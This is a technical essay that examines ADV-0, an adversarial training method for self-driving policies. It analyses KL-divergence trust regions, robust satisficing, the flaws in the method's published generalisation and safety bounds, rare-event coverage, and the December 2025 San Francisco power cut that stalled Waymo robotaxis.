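The guarantee can fail completely if an event lies outside the prior's support. Suppose the prior gives zero probability to a fallen tree, but 1% of drives contain one and the other 99% follow the prior. The divergence is then infinite, so the formula gives no lower limit on the average return. The actual average is 46.0 if a drive with a fallen tree returns −50, and −3.5 if it returns −5,000.

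*Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) notes the same limit for a wider class of guarantees that weaken with distance, saying that the constraint is void where the distance is infinite. Changing the temperature τ does not help, because an infinite distance multiplied by any positive τ is still infinite.

Extra knowledge about the policy can restore a guarantee. The soft minimum depends only on how often each return occurs under the prior, so a designer may treat two events with the same return as one event. If a drive with a fallen tree is known to return at least 0, the designer can count it as a wrong-way vehicle, which returns 0. The traffic is then only 0.016 nats from the prior, and the guaranteed return is 38.7. Similarly, a designer can ignore harmless novelties, such as cars of a new shape that the ego policy handles exactly as it handles old ones. But the designer must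 know how the policy performs in events that training never included, which is often what the designer wanted to find out.

Another remedy is to change the prior. Yan and colleagues use Laplace smoothing, which mixes the observed distribution with a uniform one so that every listed outcome has some probability. Suppose the designer gives fallen trees a share of 0.01% in the prior, and a drive with a fallen tree returns −50. Traffic with 1% fallen trees is then 0.036 nats from the prior, and the guarantee is 33.1. Even this small share lowers the soft minimum from 38.9 to 33.4, because the adversary can now use fallen trees as well. Smoothing also works only for events that someone has listed and that the simulator can produce.

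### Making the slope the objective

In the penalised game, the designer fixes the slope τ and looks for the policy whose guarantee starts highest. In robust satisficing, the designer chooses an acceptable return, T, rather than a slope, and looks for the policy whose guarantee falls most slowly from T. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) credits the data-driven version to Long and colleagues, and extends a form that measures the gap between distributions by Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart outcomes are. Yan and colleagues use KL divergence instead.

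In the notation used here, Yan and colleagues minimise τ subject to

J(π, Q) ≥ T − τ · D(Q‖P) for every Q within the prior's support

They work with losses instead of returns, and write λ for the temperature called τ here and τ for the target called T here. They prove that this infinite list of constraints is equivalent to the single constraint that the policy's soft minimum at temperature τ is at least T. The linear guarantee is therefore the whole objective of their method, whereas in ADV-0's game it is a by-product of equilibrium.

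In the three-event example, a target of 40 requires a slope of 11.1 points per nat, and a target of 45 requires 27.9. A target of 48 is impossible because the policy averages 47.0 under the prior. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) points out that the method gives up some performance on the training distribution in exchange for robustness on another, because it doesn't minimise the training loss.

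A target is easier to discuss than a temperature because an operator can say what average return is acceptable in ordinary traffic, but is unlikely to have an opinion about points per nat. However, *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* criticises such guarantees for depending on an arbitrary target. In the example, raising the target by 5 points makes the slope two and a half times as steep, and the method does not determine whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

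Experiments outside control give some support for the approach. *Robust Conic Satisficing* cites earlier studies on well-known data sets in which satisficing generally beat robust optimisation when the parameters of both were tuned by cross-validation. Yan and colleagues report better results than competing methods in three machine-learning tasks, including classification with many rare classes. None of these tests involved a policy whose actions affect what it observes next.

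Yan and colleagues also prove a limit on the probability of a low return in a single drive, whereas the floor covers only averages. Under the prior, the probability that a drive's return is at least α below the target is at most exp(−α/τ). With a target of 38.9 and τ = 10, the probability of a return of 20 or less is at most 15%, and the true figure is 10%. For a return of 0, the limit is 2.0% and the true figure is 0.1%. These limits apply to traffic that follows the prior, not to single drives after the traffic has changed.

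Another theorem applies when the reference distribution is estimated from N samples. With K possible outcomes, 2N times the divergence of the true distribution from the sample approaches a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom as N grows. With three outcomes and 1,000 recorded drives, the true distribution would lie within 0.003 nats of the record with 95% probability, a loss of 0.03 points at τ = 10. But 1,000 drives are too few for this approximation when one outcome has a probability of 0.1%. There is a 37% chance that the record contains no example of that outcome, which would make the divergence infinite.

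### Earlier forms in control and economics

Engineers and economists studied KL limits on an adversary long before ADV-0. In *Minimax optimal control of stochastic uncertain systems with relative entropy constraints*, Petersen, James and Dupuis (2000) considered a system subject to random noise whose distribution the engineer knows only approximately. They studied the constrained form of the problem, limiting the relative entropy (KL divergence) between the engineer's noise model and the true noise, and sought the best controller for the worst case.

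Such problems are closely related to risk-sensitive control, which weights large costs more than proportionally. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2025) explains the connection through the same duality as above. A risk-averse controller that scores its costs by an exponential average behaves as if an adversary were changing the system's random transitions and incurring a penalty for each nat of change. The paper describes risk-sensitive control as a soft version of distributionally robust control in which the designer fixes the multiplier in advance instead of calculating it from a radius. A designer who maximises the soft minimum of a driving policy is therefore choosing a risk-averse policy, whether or not training includes an adversary.

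Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought these ideas into economics. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (2006), which they wrote with two colleagues, describes a decision maker who has an approximate model and fears the data come from a distorted version of it. Relative entropy limits the distortion. The paper relates several zero-sum games of this kind to one another, to risk sensitivity, and to the older theory in which decision makers judge each plan by its worst expected result over a set of models.

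*Constraint and Multiplier Preferences* (2016), a set of slides by Hansen and Sargent, distinguishes two ways to rank plans. Constraint preferences use a fixed amount of relative entropy, which gives every plan the same set of models and corresponds to a trust region with radius δ. Multiplier preferences use a fixed penalty instead, which corresponds to the penalised game with temperature τ. The two can rank plans differently, although a Lagrange multiplier links them at any particular solution.

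### Conditions for the guarantee

In its simplest form, the guarantee assumes that a saddle point exists. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and Their Connection to Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) analyses games in which nature chooses the distribution of disturbances after seeing the controller's action. It gives an example with no equilibrium, because the result depends on who moves first, and convexity conditions under which the order doesn't matter. Even without an equilibrium, an ego policy with the highest soft minimum still earns at least that soft minimum less τ per nat, though it may not be the best reply to any adversary.

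A more practical requirement is that the adversary must have found the worst distribution. Designers take the final training score as V\*, and a weak adversary makes this score too high. For a fixed ego policy, the error is exactly τ · D(Q‖Q\*), where Q is the trained adversary. Correcting the error lowers the whole line by this amount without changing its slope. In the three-event example, an adversary that never moved from the prior would give a score of 47.0, which is 8.1 too high. The line would then put the return at 36.0 for traffic in which the policy earns only 27.9.

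The adversary must also be free to choose any distribution over the events. ADV-0's generator can represent only some distributions, so the saddle-point inequality holds only for those. Leaving out an event causes a larger error at lower temperatures, where the line is flatter and depends more on the rarest events. If the adversary cannot produce the wrong-way vehicle, the calculated guarantee is too high by 0.5 points at τ = 10, 2.2 points at τ = 5 and 10.8 points at τ = 2.

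Estimating the soft minimum from a frozen policy's test drives avoids the need for a trained adversary, but leads to a similar problem. A sample of 100 drives from the prior has a 90% chance of containing no wrong-way vehicle, and its estimate would then be too high. Kim and Sreenath show that sampling errors of this kind raise the estimate on average. They also give a limit on the error that, for values between −M and M and a sample of size m, is of the order of

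τ · exp(2M/τ) / √m

If returns span 50 points, M is 25. Ignoring the unknown constant, an error limit of 1 point requires about 2 million drives at τ = 10 and about 2 × 10²² at τ = 2. Actual errors can be much smaller than this limit, as in an example with only three kinds of drive. Still, a designer who wants a gentle slope has to know far more about the tail of the prior.

The guarantee also depends on how distance is measured. In the game for which Nie and colleagues prove convergence, the penalty applies at every step, discounted like the rewards, instead of once to the whole trajectory. A shift of 0.01 nats at each of 90 steps then adds up to 0.60 nats at γ = 0.99, which lowers the guarantee by 6 points at τ = 10. The total also depends on which states the ego policy visits, so the same drivers may be at different distances for two ego policies.

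Splitting a budget for whole trajectories into steps can be awkward. A standard approach is to enlarge the set of models until it is rectangular, so that the adversary's options at one step don't depend on its choices at others. In *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent (2022) find that this can make the decision problem degenerate once the decision maker also fears that every model in the set is slightly wrong.

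ADV-0's penalty compares the adversary with the prior within each recorded scene and then averages over scenes. The adversary cannot choose the scenes, so the guarantee covers changes in how the other vehicle drives, but not changes in the mix of roads and starting positions. Suppose half of the scenes have a soft minimum of 45 and the other half 25, for an average of 35. In a city with only the harder scenes, the guaranteed return falls from 35 to 25, even though drivers behave the same way.

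Yan and colleagues have a version of their method for grouped data that could handle such a change. It applies one penalty to changes in the mix of groups and another to changes within each group. If scenes are the groups and both penalties are 10 per nat, the combined soft minimum is 30.7. The city with only the harder scenes is ln 2, or 0.69, nats away, so its guaranteed return is 23.8 if the drivers there follow the prior. This is slightly lower than 25, but the designer no longer needs to know in advance which scenes the city has.

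Finally, the guarantee allows the frequencies of events to change after training, but assumes that the return in each event, J(π, y), stays the same. Worn tyres could lower the return for every trajectory of the other vehicle without changing the distribution of trajectories, and so without changing the KL divergence. To cover worn tyres, a designer would have to make grip part of the event y and give poor grip some probability in the prior.

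Robustness to changes in the reward requires a separate argument. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) studies a penalty on the ego policy itself for moving away from a reference policy. By similar mathematics, this penalty protects the policy against an imagined adversary that alters the rewards within a limited set, which depends on the penalty's strength and the reference policy. SAC, one of the algorithms that can train ADV-0's ego policy, adds a bonus for randomness that has this effect. The bonus may make the policy less sensitive to a badly specified reward, but it doesn't extend the trust region around the traffic prior.

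## Does the published generalisation bound support the claim made for it?

The published bound does not support the claim that an equilibrium policy performs well throughout the trust region. It applies equally to untrained policies and lacks a term for real traffic that differs from the prior. At realistic distances, it is also too loose to rule out any possible return.

### The claim in its two versions

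In the first version of their paper, posted in March 2026, Nie and colleagues wrote that the equilibrium policy is "theoretically guaranteed to perform well" under any other distribution in the trust region, and that training maximises a certified lower bound on real-world performance. In the revision of 6 November 2026, they say only that performance at the equilibrium "can theoretically be related" to such distributions, but they still claim "a certified lower bound on real-world performance" in the abstract.

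Both versions rely on the same theorem. Write W for the distribution of events in the real world, with Q and P as before for the adversary and the prior. The theorem states that

J(π, W) ≥ J(π, Q) − [ √2 · γ · V_max / (1 − γ) ] · √D(Q‖P)

V_max is an upper limit on the ego policy's expected return from any state, and the divergence is an average over scenes. Under the bound, the policy's return in the real world is at least its return against the adversary, minus a penalty that grows with the adversary's distance from the prior.

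### How the proof works

The proof starts from the simulation lemma, which compares the returns of one policy in two worlds. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to work by Kearns and Singh in 2002 on efficient exploration. The version that Nie and colleagues use is an exact identity:

J(π, W) − J(π, Q) = γ · Σ γᵗ · E[ E_W V(s′) − E_Q V(s′) ]

V(s′) is the policy's expected return from the next state onward in the adversary's traffic. The outer average is over the states the policy reaches at step t in real traffic. If a drive begins in real traffic and switches to the adversary's traffic at some step, delaying the switch by one step changes the expected return by one term of the sum. The identity holds because these changes add up to the difference in expected return between a drive wholly in the adversary's traffic and one wholly in real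 traffic.

The next step bounds the size of each term using total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If cut-ins rise from 1% to 10% of drives, the total variation is 0.09. When V lies between −V_max and V_max, its averages under two distributions differ by at most 2 · V_max times their total variation.

The identity involves the real-world distribution W and the adversary's distribution Q, so the bound should contain the total variation between them. Nie and colleagues instead use the total variation between the prior P and Q. They justify this by assuming that the prior, which comes from a large set of driving records, is "a high-fidelity approximation of the real-world dynamics". The rest of the proof treats W as equal to P.

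Summing the terms gives a factor of γ/(1 − γ). Pinsker's inequality then converts total variation into KL divergence:

total variation ≤ √( D(Q‖P) / 2 )

In the cut-in example, the divergence is 0.144 nats, so Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.27 on the total variation, three times the true value. Combining these factors gives the penalty in the theorem.

Some of the paper's results are relevant to the assumption about the prior. A policy trained with PPO on recorded traffic earned an average return of 51.7 in recorded scenes and 52.1 when the prior, the unmodified generator, supplied one vehicle's trajectory. It crashed in 16.8% of the recorded scenes and 12.5% of the generated ones, so the prior matched the recordings closely on average return but less closely on crashes.

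### The proof does not use the equilibrium

The theorem shows only that a policy earns similar returns in similar environments. The proof does not require the ego policy to be well trained or the adversary to be harmful, so the theorem also holds for a policy that parks the car at the start of every drive, and for an adversary that makes traffic easier. The same steps also show that the policy earns at most its return against the adversary plus the penalty.

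Because the theorem allows any adversary, a designer can ask which one gives the highest lower bound. The answer is no adversary at all. If Q equals P, the penalty is zero and the bound is J(π, P). Every other choice gives a bound that is no higher, since the simulation lemma also applies to P and Q and shows that

J(π, P) ≥ J(π, Q) − penalty

In the three-event example, the policy earns 47.0 under the prior, so the bound with no adversary is 47.0. With the Gibbs adversary at τ = 10 and V_max = 50, the bound is 27.9 minus about 7,340.

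This conflicts with Nie and colleagues' account of their two loops, in which the outer loop raises the first term of the bound and the inner loop reduces the penalty by limiting the KL divergence. The outer loop does raise the first term for a fixed adversary. But the inner loop cannot reduce the penalty, because the generator starts as an exact copy of the prior, where the divergence is zero, and training can only increase it. The inner loop also lowers the first term, because it searches for traffic in which the ego policy earns less. The best inner loop for maximising this bound would therefore leave the generator unchanged.

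Lobel and Parr give a related result in which training does matter. If a policy is optimal in an approximation of the real world, its real-world return falls short of the best possible by at most twice the limit on the value difference between the two worlds. An equilibrium policy is a best reply to its adversary, so the result applies to it. This result comes closer to what "perform well" suggests, but it doubles a penalty that is already very large.

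### When real traffic follows the prior

If W equals P, as the proof assumes, the guarantee for an ego policy trained against a Gibbs adversary needs no penalty. The distance from the prior is then zero, so by the linear guarantee of the penalised game, the policy's return under W is at least its return against the adversary plus a bonus of τ · D(Q\*‖P). In the three-event example the bonus is 11 points, while the published theorem subtracts thousands of points.

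The test results are consistent with this. Averaged over six learning algorithms, policies trained with ADV-0 earned 49.6 in recorded traffic and 44.6 in ADV-0's adversarial traffic. Policies from the other four training methods also earned more in recorded traffic than in any of the four kinds of adversarial traffic. A designer would expect this without a theorem, because a car should do better when nobody is trying to obstruct it. It would be more useful to know how the policies perform in traffic that is harder than the prior.

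### When real traffic differs from the prior

Nie and colleagues intend the theorem to answer that question. In a remark after the proof, they say W stands for any distribution within the trust region, including the rare events of real driving. But the proof replaces W with P, and the two can be far apart even when both lie in the region.

The brisk policy from the first example is a counterexample. It earns 49.6 under the prior and 46.0 when 10% of drives contain a cut-in, a traffic distribution within a trust region of radius 0.15 nats. If Q equals P, the penalty is zero, and the theorem, read as the remark suggests, guarantees a return of at least 49.6 in the traffic with more cut-ins, which is 3.6 points more than the policy actually earns there.

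The triangle inequality repairs the statement. The total variation between W and Q is at most the total variation between W and P plus that between P and Q. Pinsker's inequality applies to each part, and the corrected theorem is

J(π, W) ≥ J(π, Q) − [ √2 · γ · V_max / (1 − γ) ] · ( √D(Q‖P) + √D(W‖P) )

If both distributions lie at the edge of the trust region, the penalty is twice the published one. The additional term does not depend on Q, so the bound is still highest with no adversary.

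The same remark contains a better argument, based on Nie and colleagues' point that the adversary seeks the lowest return within the region. If it finds the worst distribution there, the saddle-point inequality gives the floor directly, with no penalty and no need for the simulation lemma or Pinsker's inequality. The published theorem does not require that condition, but it is weak because it holds for any adversary.

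### How large is the penalty?

All six learning algorithms in the paper use a discount factor of 0.99. The penalty is therefore about 140 (√2 × 0.99/0.01) times V_max times the square root of the divergence.

A bound on the return is informative only if it rules out some possible return. If returns can range from −V_max to V_max, a penalty of 2 · V_max or more rules out nothing, so the divergence must be below 0.0002 nats for the bound to be informative. If returns can't be negative, the limit falls to 0.00005 nats. With that divergence, an adversary could raise cut-ins from 1% of drives to only 1.1%, which is too small a change to be useful in training.

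The paper reports a "KL drift" of 0.27 for ADV-0 after two million training steps. If this is the divergence in the theorem, the penalty is 73 times V_max. Nie and colleagues define V_max as the largest reward in a single step divided by 1 − γ. Reaching the destination earns 10 points, so V_max is at least 1,000 and the penalty is about 73,000 points. Average returns in the paper's tests of reinforcement-learning policies range from about 30 to 55. A designer could use a smaller V_max because a car reaches its destination only once per drive, but a V_max of 100 would still give a penalty of about 7,300 points.

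The paper doesn't define KL drift, so it may measure something other than the generator's divergence from the prior. The same table gives 0.11 for CAT and 0.18 for the version of ADV-0 that leaves the generator unchanged. An unchanged generator has zero divergence from the prior, so KL drift can't measure that divergence alone. It might include the effect of selecting one of the 32 candidates, or describe changes in the ego policy.

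Selection can move the traffic much further than 0.27 nats. If the candidates are independent draws and the system always picks the worst, the selected trajectories are ln 32 − 31/32 ≈ 2.5 nats from the generator's distribution. The penalty at that distance is 221 times V_max. A higher selection temperature reduces the distance, but the distance would have to fall by a factor of more than 10,000 before the theorem became informative.

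### Tighter versions of the lemma

Part of the bound's looseness comes from the simulation lemma. The standard form has half the constant in ADV-0's theorem, because it assumes values range from 0 to V_max instead of −V_max to V_max. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states the lemma with this smaller constant. ADV-0's rewards include deductions for crashes, so a few returns may be negative, but the full range down to −V_max is unnecessary. Halving the constant still leaves a penalty of 36 times V_max at 0.27 nats.

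Lobel and Parr explain why the standard lemma gives such large numbers. Its proof assumes that a fresh share of probability goes to the wrong states at every step, so after a few steps the total exceeds 1. They instead track how much the distributions of states in the two worlds overlap. If the total variation at each step is at most ν, the overlap after t steps is at least (1 − ν)ᵗ. At 0.27 nats, Pinsker's inequality allows ν to be as large as 0.37. The guaranteed overlap is then 63% after one step and 1% after ten steps (one second of driving).

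When the two worlds have the same rewards, their result limits the loss to

V_max · γν / (1 − γ + γν)

This bound never exceeds V_max, however different the worlds are, and for small ν it is close to the standard lemma. But at 0.27 nats it still allows the ego policy to lose up to 97% of V_max. Applying the same overlap argument to a 90-step drive without discounting also allows a loss of up to 97% of the largest possible return.

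Lobel and Parr prove that their bound cannot be improved without further information about the two environments. Their example is a system that earns one point per step forever in one environment, but in the other has a chance ν at every step of falling into a state where it never earns anything again. The difference in return equals their bound exactly. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites their work to argue that improvements must come from what a system learns to optimise rather than from a tighter analysis of the gap between simulator and reality.

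An analysis of ADV-0 can also use the fact that its adversary chooses only once per drive. The simulation lemma treats every step as a new draw, but a vehicle that has begun to cut in is already committed to its trajectory.

A direct calculation avoids the problem. Let J(π, y) be the ego policy's expected return when the other vehicle follows trajectory y, and let B be the difference between the highest and lowest of these returns. The average return depends on the traffic only through the probabilities of the trajectories, so

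J(π, W) ≥ J(π, Q) − B · (total variation between W and Q)

This bound has no factor of 1/(1 − γ) because the drive contains only one draw. In the cut-in example, B is 40 and the total variation is 0.09, so the loss can be at most 3.6 points, which is exactly what the brisk policy loses. ADV-0's theorem allows a loss of 2,661 points for the same change when V_max is 50.

The table compares the largest loss each result allows, as a multiple of V_max. It assumes returns lie between 0 and V_max and uses Pinsker's inequality throughout.

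| Divergence between the two worlds (nats) | ADV-0's theorem | Standard lemma | Lobel and Parr | One draw per drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.005 |
| 0.001 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 14 | 7.0 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 0.27 | 73 | 36 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| 1.10 | 147 | 73 | 0.99 | 0.74 |

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 100 and a policy averages 44.6 against its adversary, as ADV-0's policies did in their own adversarial traffic. The published theorem then guarantees a return above zero only up to a divergence of 0.00001 nats. Lobel and Parr's formula extends this limit to 0.0001 nats, and the calculation for one draw per drive extends it to 0.4 nats.

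A bound that works at 0.4 nats could be useful, so most of the numerical problem comes from the simulation lemma. But the improved bound still doesn't distinguish trained from untrained policies or account for the adversary's earlier search for harmful traffic. The linear guarantee does account for that search and can be much stronger. In the three-event example, the linear formula guarantees a return of 31.6 for traffic 0.73 nats from the prior, while subtracting the one-draw penalty from the average under the prior gives 16.8.

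### The safety certificate

Nie and colleagues prove a second theorem about safety costs, such as a charge of 1 for a collision. If the ego policy's expected cost against the adversary is at most d, then its expected cost in the real world is at most

d + [ √2 · γ · C_max / (1 − γ)² ] · √D(Q‖P)

where C_max is the largest cost in one step. They call this a worst-case safety certificate. The proof repeats the steps of the first theorem, including the replacement of the real world by the prior, so the missing term is missing here as well.

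With a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier is about 14,000. At a divergence of 0.27 nats, the certificate allows an expected cost of d plus 7,275 when C_max is 1, but no average cost in the paper exceeds 1.4. The divergence would have to be below about 5 billionths of a nat for the added cost to be less than 1.

The saddle point can support the claim about returns but not the certificate, because ADV-0's adversary minimises return rather than maximising cost. In the earlier example of the blocked junction, an uneventful drive might return 60, a crash late in the route 35 and a blocked junction 10. If crashes and blocked junctions each occur in 1% of drives under the prior, the Gibbs adversary at τ = 5 blocks the junction in almost 99% of drives and reduces the share with a crash to 0.67%. A policy could therefore meet a crash limit of 0.7% against this adversary and exceed it in ordinary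 traffic.

Nie and colleagues describe their adversary as designed to maximise risk. In their tests, the average cost was higher in the adversary's traffic (0.60) than in recorded traffic (0.48). This is evidence about the policies and scenes they tested, but the theorem's proof does not guarantee the increase.

The trained policies may also fail the certificate's starting condition. Two of the six algorithms, PPO-Lag and SAC-Lag, train with an explicit cost limit. In ADV-0's adversarial traffic, PPO-Lag had an average cost of 0.67 against a limit of 0.4, and SAC-Lag had an average cost of 0.54 against a limit of 0.3. If the limits and the reported costs use the same units, neither algorithm met its limit against the adversary. The theorem would still apply with the measured cost as d, but the bound would then start from a higher cost than the designer had asked for.

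Treating each drive as a single draw again gives a more useful bound. The probability of a crash in real traffic is at most the probability in adversarial traffic plus the total variation between the two traffic distributions. ADV-0's policies crashed in 28.9% of drives in its adversarial traffic, so at a divergence of 0.27 nats the real-world crash rate is at most 66%. The measured rate in recorded traffic was 15.9%.

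### The authors' defence

Nie and colleagues present the theory as the formal motivation for what ADV-0 optimises, and the program as a practical approximation of that theory. On this view, the bound only needs to justify a surrogate objective, a quantity that is easier to optimise than real-world performance and tends to improve with it, so the bound's numerical value matters less.

A loose bound can lead to a good algorithm, as TRPO showed in reinforcement learning. The theoretical penalty in TRPO's original bound was also too severe to use, because it would have made each update tiny. Schulman and colleagues replaced the penalty with a cap on the step size, and the resulting method worked well.

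The comparison is limited, however, because TRPO's bound justifies a policy update when the estimated improvement exceeds the penalty, whereas ADV-0's bound never favours an adversary over the unmodified prior. ADV-0's bound therefore supports keeping the generator close to ordinary traffic, but gives no reason to move it away. Nie and colleagues could motivate the whole objective better with the saddle-point inequality.

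They also defend the assumption that real events lie within the trust region. They call it strong but necessary for any method that relies on data-driven simulation, and say it restricts the long tail to rare but plausible events. The revised discussion limits the guarantee to events within the physical plausibility that the generator has learned. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because a simulator can't provide evidence about events unrelated to what it simulates. But accepting it doesn't supply the missing term or reduce the penalty, since both problems arise even for traffic well inside the region.

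A defensible version of the original claim would replace the published penalty with a measure of how well the adversary has done its job. Suppose that no distribution in the trust region lowers the ego policy's return by more than ε below its return against the trained adversary. Then for every W in the region,

J(π, W) ≥ J(π, Q) − ε

If ε were 2 points, a policy that earns 44.6 against its adversary would earn at least 42.6 anywhere in the region. The value of ε for ADV-0 is unknown because Nie and colleagues did not train new adversaries against the frozen policy.

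## Are rare real events inside the trust region?

A rare event can lie inside the trust region only if the prior gives it some probability, and training prepares the ego policy for the event only if the adversary produces it. Nie and colleagues limit their guarantee to rare but plausible events, some of which are so rare that ADV-0 could finish a training run without ever producing them.

### Rare, never sampled and impossible

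The table compares four events with different prior probabilities, for a trust region with a radius of 0.5 nats. The last two columns assume that ADV-0 draws its 32 candidates independently from the prior. Under ADV-0's published settings, a full run draws candidates for about 11,000 drives and for another 7,800 scenes during generator training, or about 600,000 candidates in total.

| Prior probability of the event | Largest share of drives the region allows | Chance of appearing among 32 candidates | Expected appearances in a run |
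|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 22% | 28% | 6,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.6% | 0.32% | 60 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.1% | 0.003% | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability, so an event's rarity has little effect on how frequent the trust region allows it to become. The theorem's adversary could raise a 1-in-100 event to 22% of drives and a 1-in-a-million event to 5%. But the 1-in-a-million event appears among the candidates 10,000 times less often than the 1-in-100 event, and it has a 55% chance of never appearing in the whole run.

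Selecting among candidates can't close this gap. Even if the adversary picks the 1-in-10,000 event every time it appears among the candidates, the event occurs in only 0.32% of drives. The resulting distribution is 0.008 nats from the prior, while the trust region extends to 0.5 nats.

Fine-tuning the generator can extend the search, but a trajectory has to appear among the candidates before ADV-0 can label it as harmful. A neural network may still generalise from similar cases. For example, if close cut-ins lower the ego policy's return, training the generator on them probably makes even closer ones more likely. Reversing up a motorway has no such intermediate steps, so the generator is less likely to find it.

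The filter that removes near-duplicate candidates also changes the figures in the table. It leaves more room for unusual trajectories, but a filter cannot add trajectories that the network cannot represent.

### What ADV-0's attacks cover

Nie and colleagues measured how often the adversary's attacks fell into two categories: scenes with a critical time to collision, and rare clusters of trajectories. Time to collision is the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course, and the critical threshold for recorded scenes is 0.4 seconds. To define the rare clusters, they sorted trajectories into ten groups by curvature, speed and displacement, and labelled the two sparsest groups as rare.

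| Adversary | Critical time to collision | Rare clusters | Collisions with the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator, attacks selected by estimated return | 54% | 14% | 36.3% |
| Generator fine-tuned during training | 69% | 25% | 40.7% |

Fine-tuning moved the attacks towards unusual and dangerous traffic. They were also less probable under the prior than attacks from CAT or the original generator, and their probabilities varied more.

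However, both categories are common enough to occur in a modest set of recordings. Of the 500 scenes that Nie and colleagues kept for testing, 7.4% had a critical time to collision and 5.2% belonged to rare clusters. Any data set sorted into ten groups will have two that are sparsest, so "rare" here means uncommon within the recordings. The result is good evidence about events like the 1-in-100 case above, but not about one-in-a-million events.

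The percentages are also shares of attacks, not of all possible rare events. A generator that repeated one unusual manoeuvre in a quarter of its attacks would score 25% for rare clusters too. A more direct test would list specific manoeuvres with very low prior probabilities and count how many the adversary finds.

ADV-0's attacks are somewhat less realistic than candidates chosen at random, but more realistic than those chosen only to cause collisions. Nie and colleagues measure realism with a penalty for physically implausible or unnatural driving. The penalty was 9.8 for candidates chosen at random, 11.4 for those chosen by estimated return, as in ADV-0, and 12.0 for those chosen only to cause collisions.

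### How small changes add up

Common behaviour can also leave the trust region if many drivers each change slightly, because KL divergence adds up across independent vehicles. It also adds up over time, and the total is the sum of the average divergence at each step, given what happened before.

Suppose that a driver's acceleration varies randomly and independently from one tenth of a second to the next. In a new city, average acceleration is higher by a tenth of its standard deviation. For a normal distribution, this shift costs half of 0.1², or 0.005 nats, per step:

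| What changes | Distance from the prior (nats) |
|---|---|
| One vehicle, one step | 0.005 |
| One vehicle, 90 steps | 0.45 |
| Two vehicles, 90 steps | 0.90 |
| Ten vehicles, 90 steps | 4.5 |

With a radius of 0.5 nats, a drive with one such driver is inside the region, but adding a second puts it outside. No driver looks unusual at any given moment, but the evidence accumulates over the drive. At 4.5 nats, a statistician who watched the whole drive would typically find the data about 90 times more probable under the new city's model than under the prior.

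The harm to the ego policy does not necessarily accumulate in the same way. At a temperature of 10, a distance of 4.5 nats lowers the guaranteed return by 45 points, even if slightly faster traffic barely reduces the car's actual return.

The total depends on how the prior models each driver. If instead every driver has a fixed style, drawn once per drive, and the average style shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, the divergence is 0.005 nats per driver. For ten drivers it is 0.05 nats, which is well inside the region. A designer who quotes a radius therefore also has to state which parts of the traffic the prior treats as independent.

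In ADV-0, the adversary controls one vehicle, and the simulator moves the others along their recorded paths. In a given scene, the prior gives zero probability to any other behaviour by those vehicles. An event in which two drivers both depart from their recorded paths, even slightly, is therefore infinitely far from the prior. To include such events, the designer would need a prior that covers several vehicles at once.

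### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation in San Francisco cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and some Waymo robotaxis stopped at or in the middle of junctions. Waymo suspended its service that day. The television report by Wang (2026), *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*, describes a city hearing the following March, where officials cited Waymo's own data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. A city supervisor described fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars.

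Waymo's cars had trouble with the number of dark traffic lights, rather than with any single one. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, quotes Waymo as saying that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation that they are making the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed and some had to wait for a response. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo attributes the gridlock across the city mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights. Waymo then announced a software update to handle power cuts better, as Bloomberg reported in *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025).

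We can't tell from these accounts what Waymo's training covered, but the incident helps show how a prior can include each part of an event and still give the whole event almost no probability. Suppose that each traffic light is dark on one drive in 1,000, and that the prior treats the lights as independent. A route with ten dark lights then has a probability of 1 in 10³⁰, and traffic in which every drive meets ten dark lights is about 69 nats from the prior. If the prior instead includes a power cut that darkens all ten lights on one day in ten years, the same traffic is only about 8.2 nats away. Individual lights rarely fail under either prior, and the difference comes almost entirely from including the common cause.

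In a simulator like ADV-0's, the adversary could not produce the power cut with any radius or number of candidates. An event there is the path of one vehicle during a nine-second scene. Nie and colleagues list the ego policy's observations as its own motion, its route, nearby traffic, and the edges and markings of the road, but not traffic lights. The simulator also has no queue of cars waiting for confirmation, so one car's request cannot delay another's.

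### Wasserstein distance

Wasserstein distance gives a way to reach some events outside the prior's support. It measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another:

cost = amount of probability moved × distance moved

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest total, over all such plans, of probability multiplied by the distance it moves. Suppose the smallest gap in any recorded cut-in is 5 metres, and in new traffic one drive in ten has a gap of 4 metres where it used to be 5. Moving 10% of the probability by 1 metre gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 metres, whereas the KL divergence is infinite. A policy trained against a Wasserstein ball would have to cope with gaps slightly smaller than any on record.

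*Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to control. They place a ball of the same radius around the next-state distribution for every state and action, and train a randomised policy for the worst case within these balls. The method requires a distance between states, which they typically derive from Euclidean distance.

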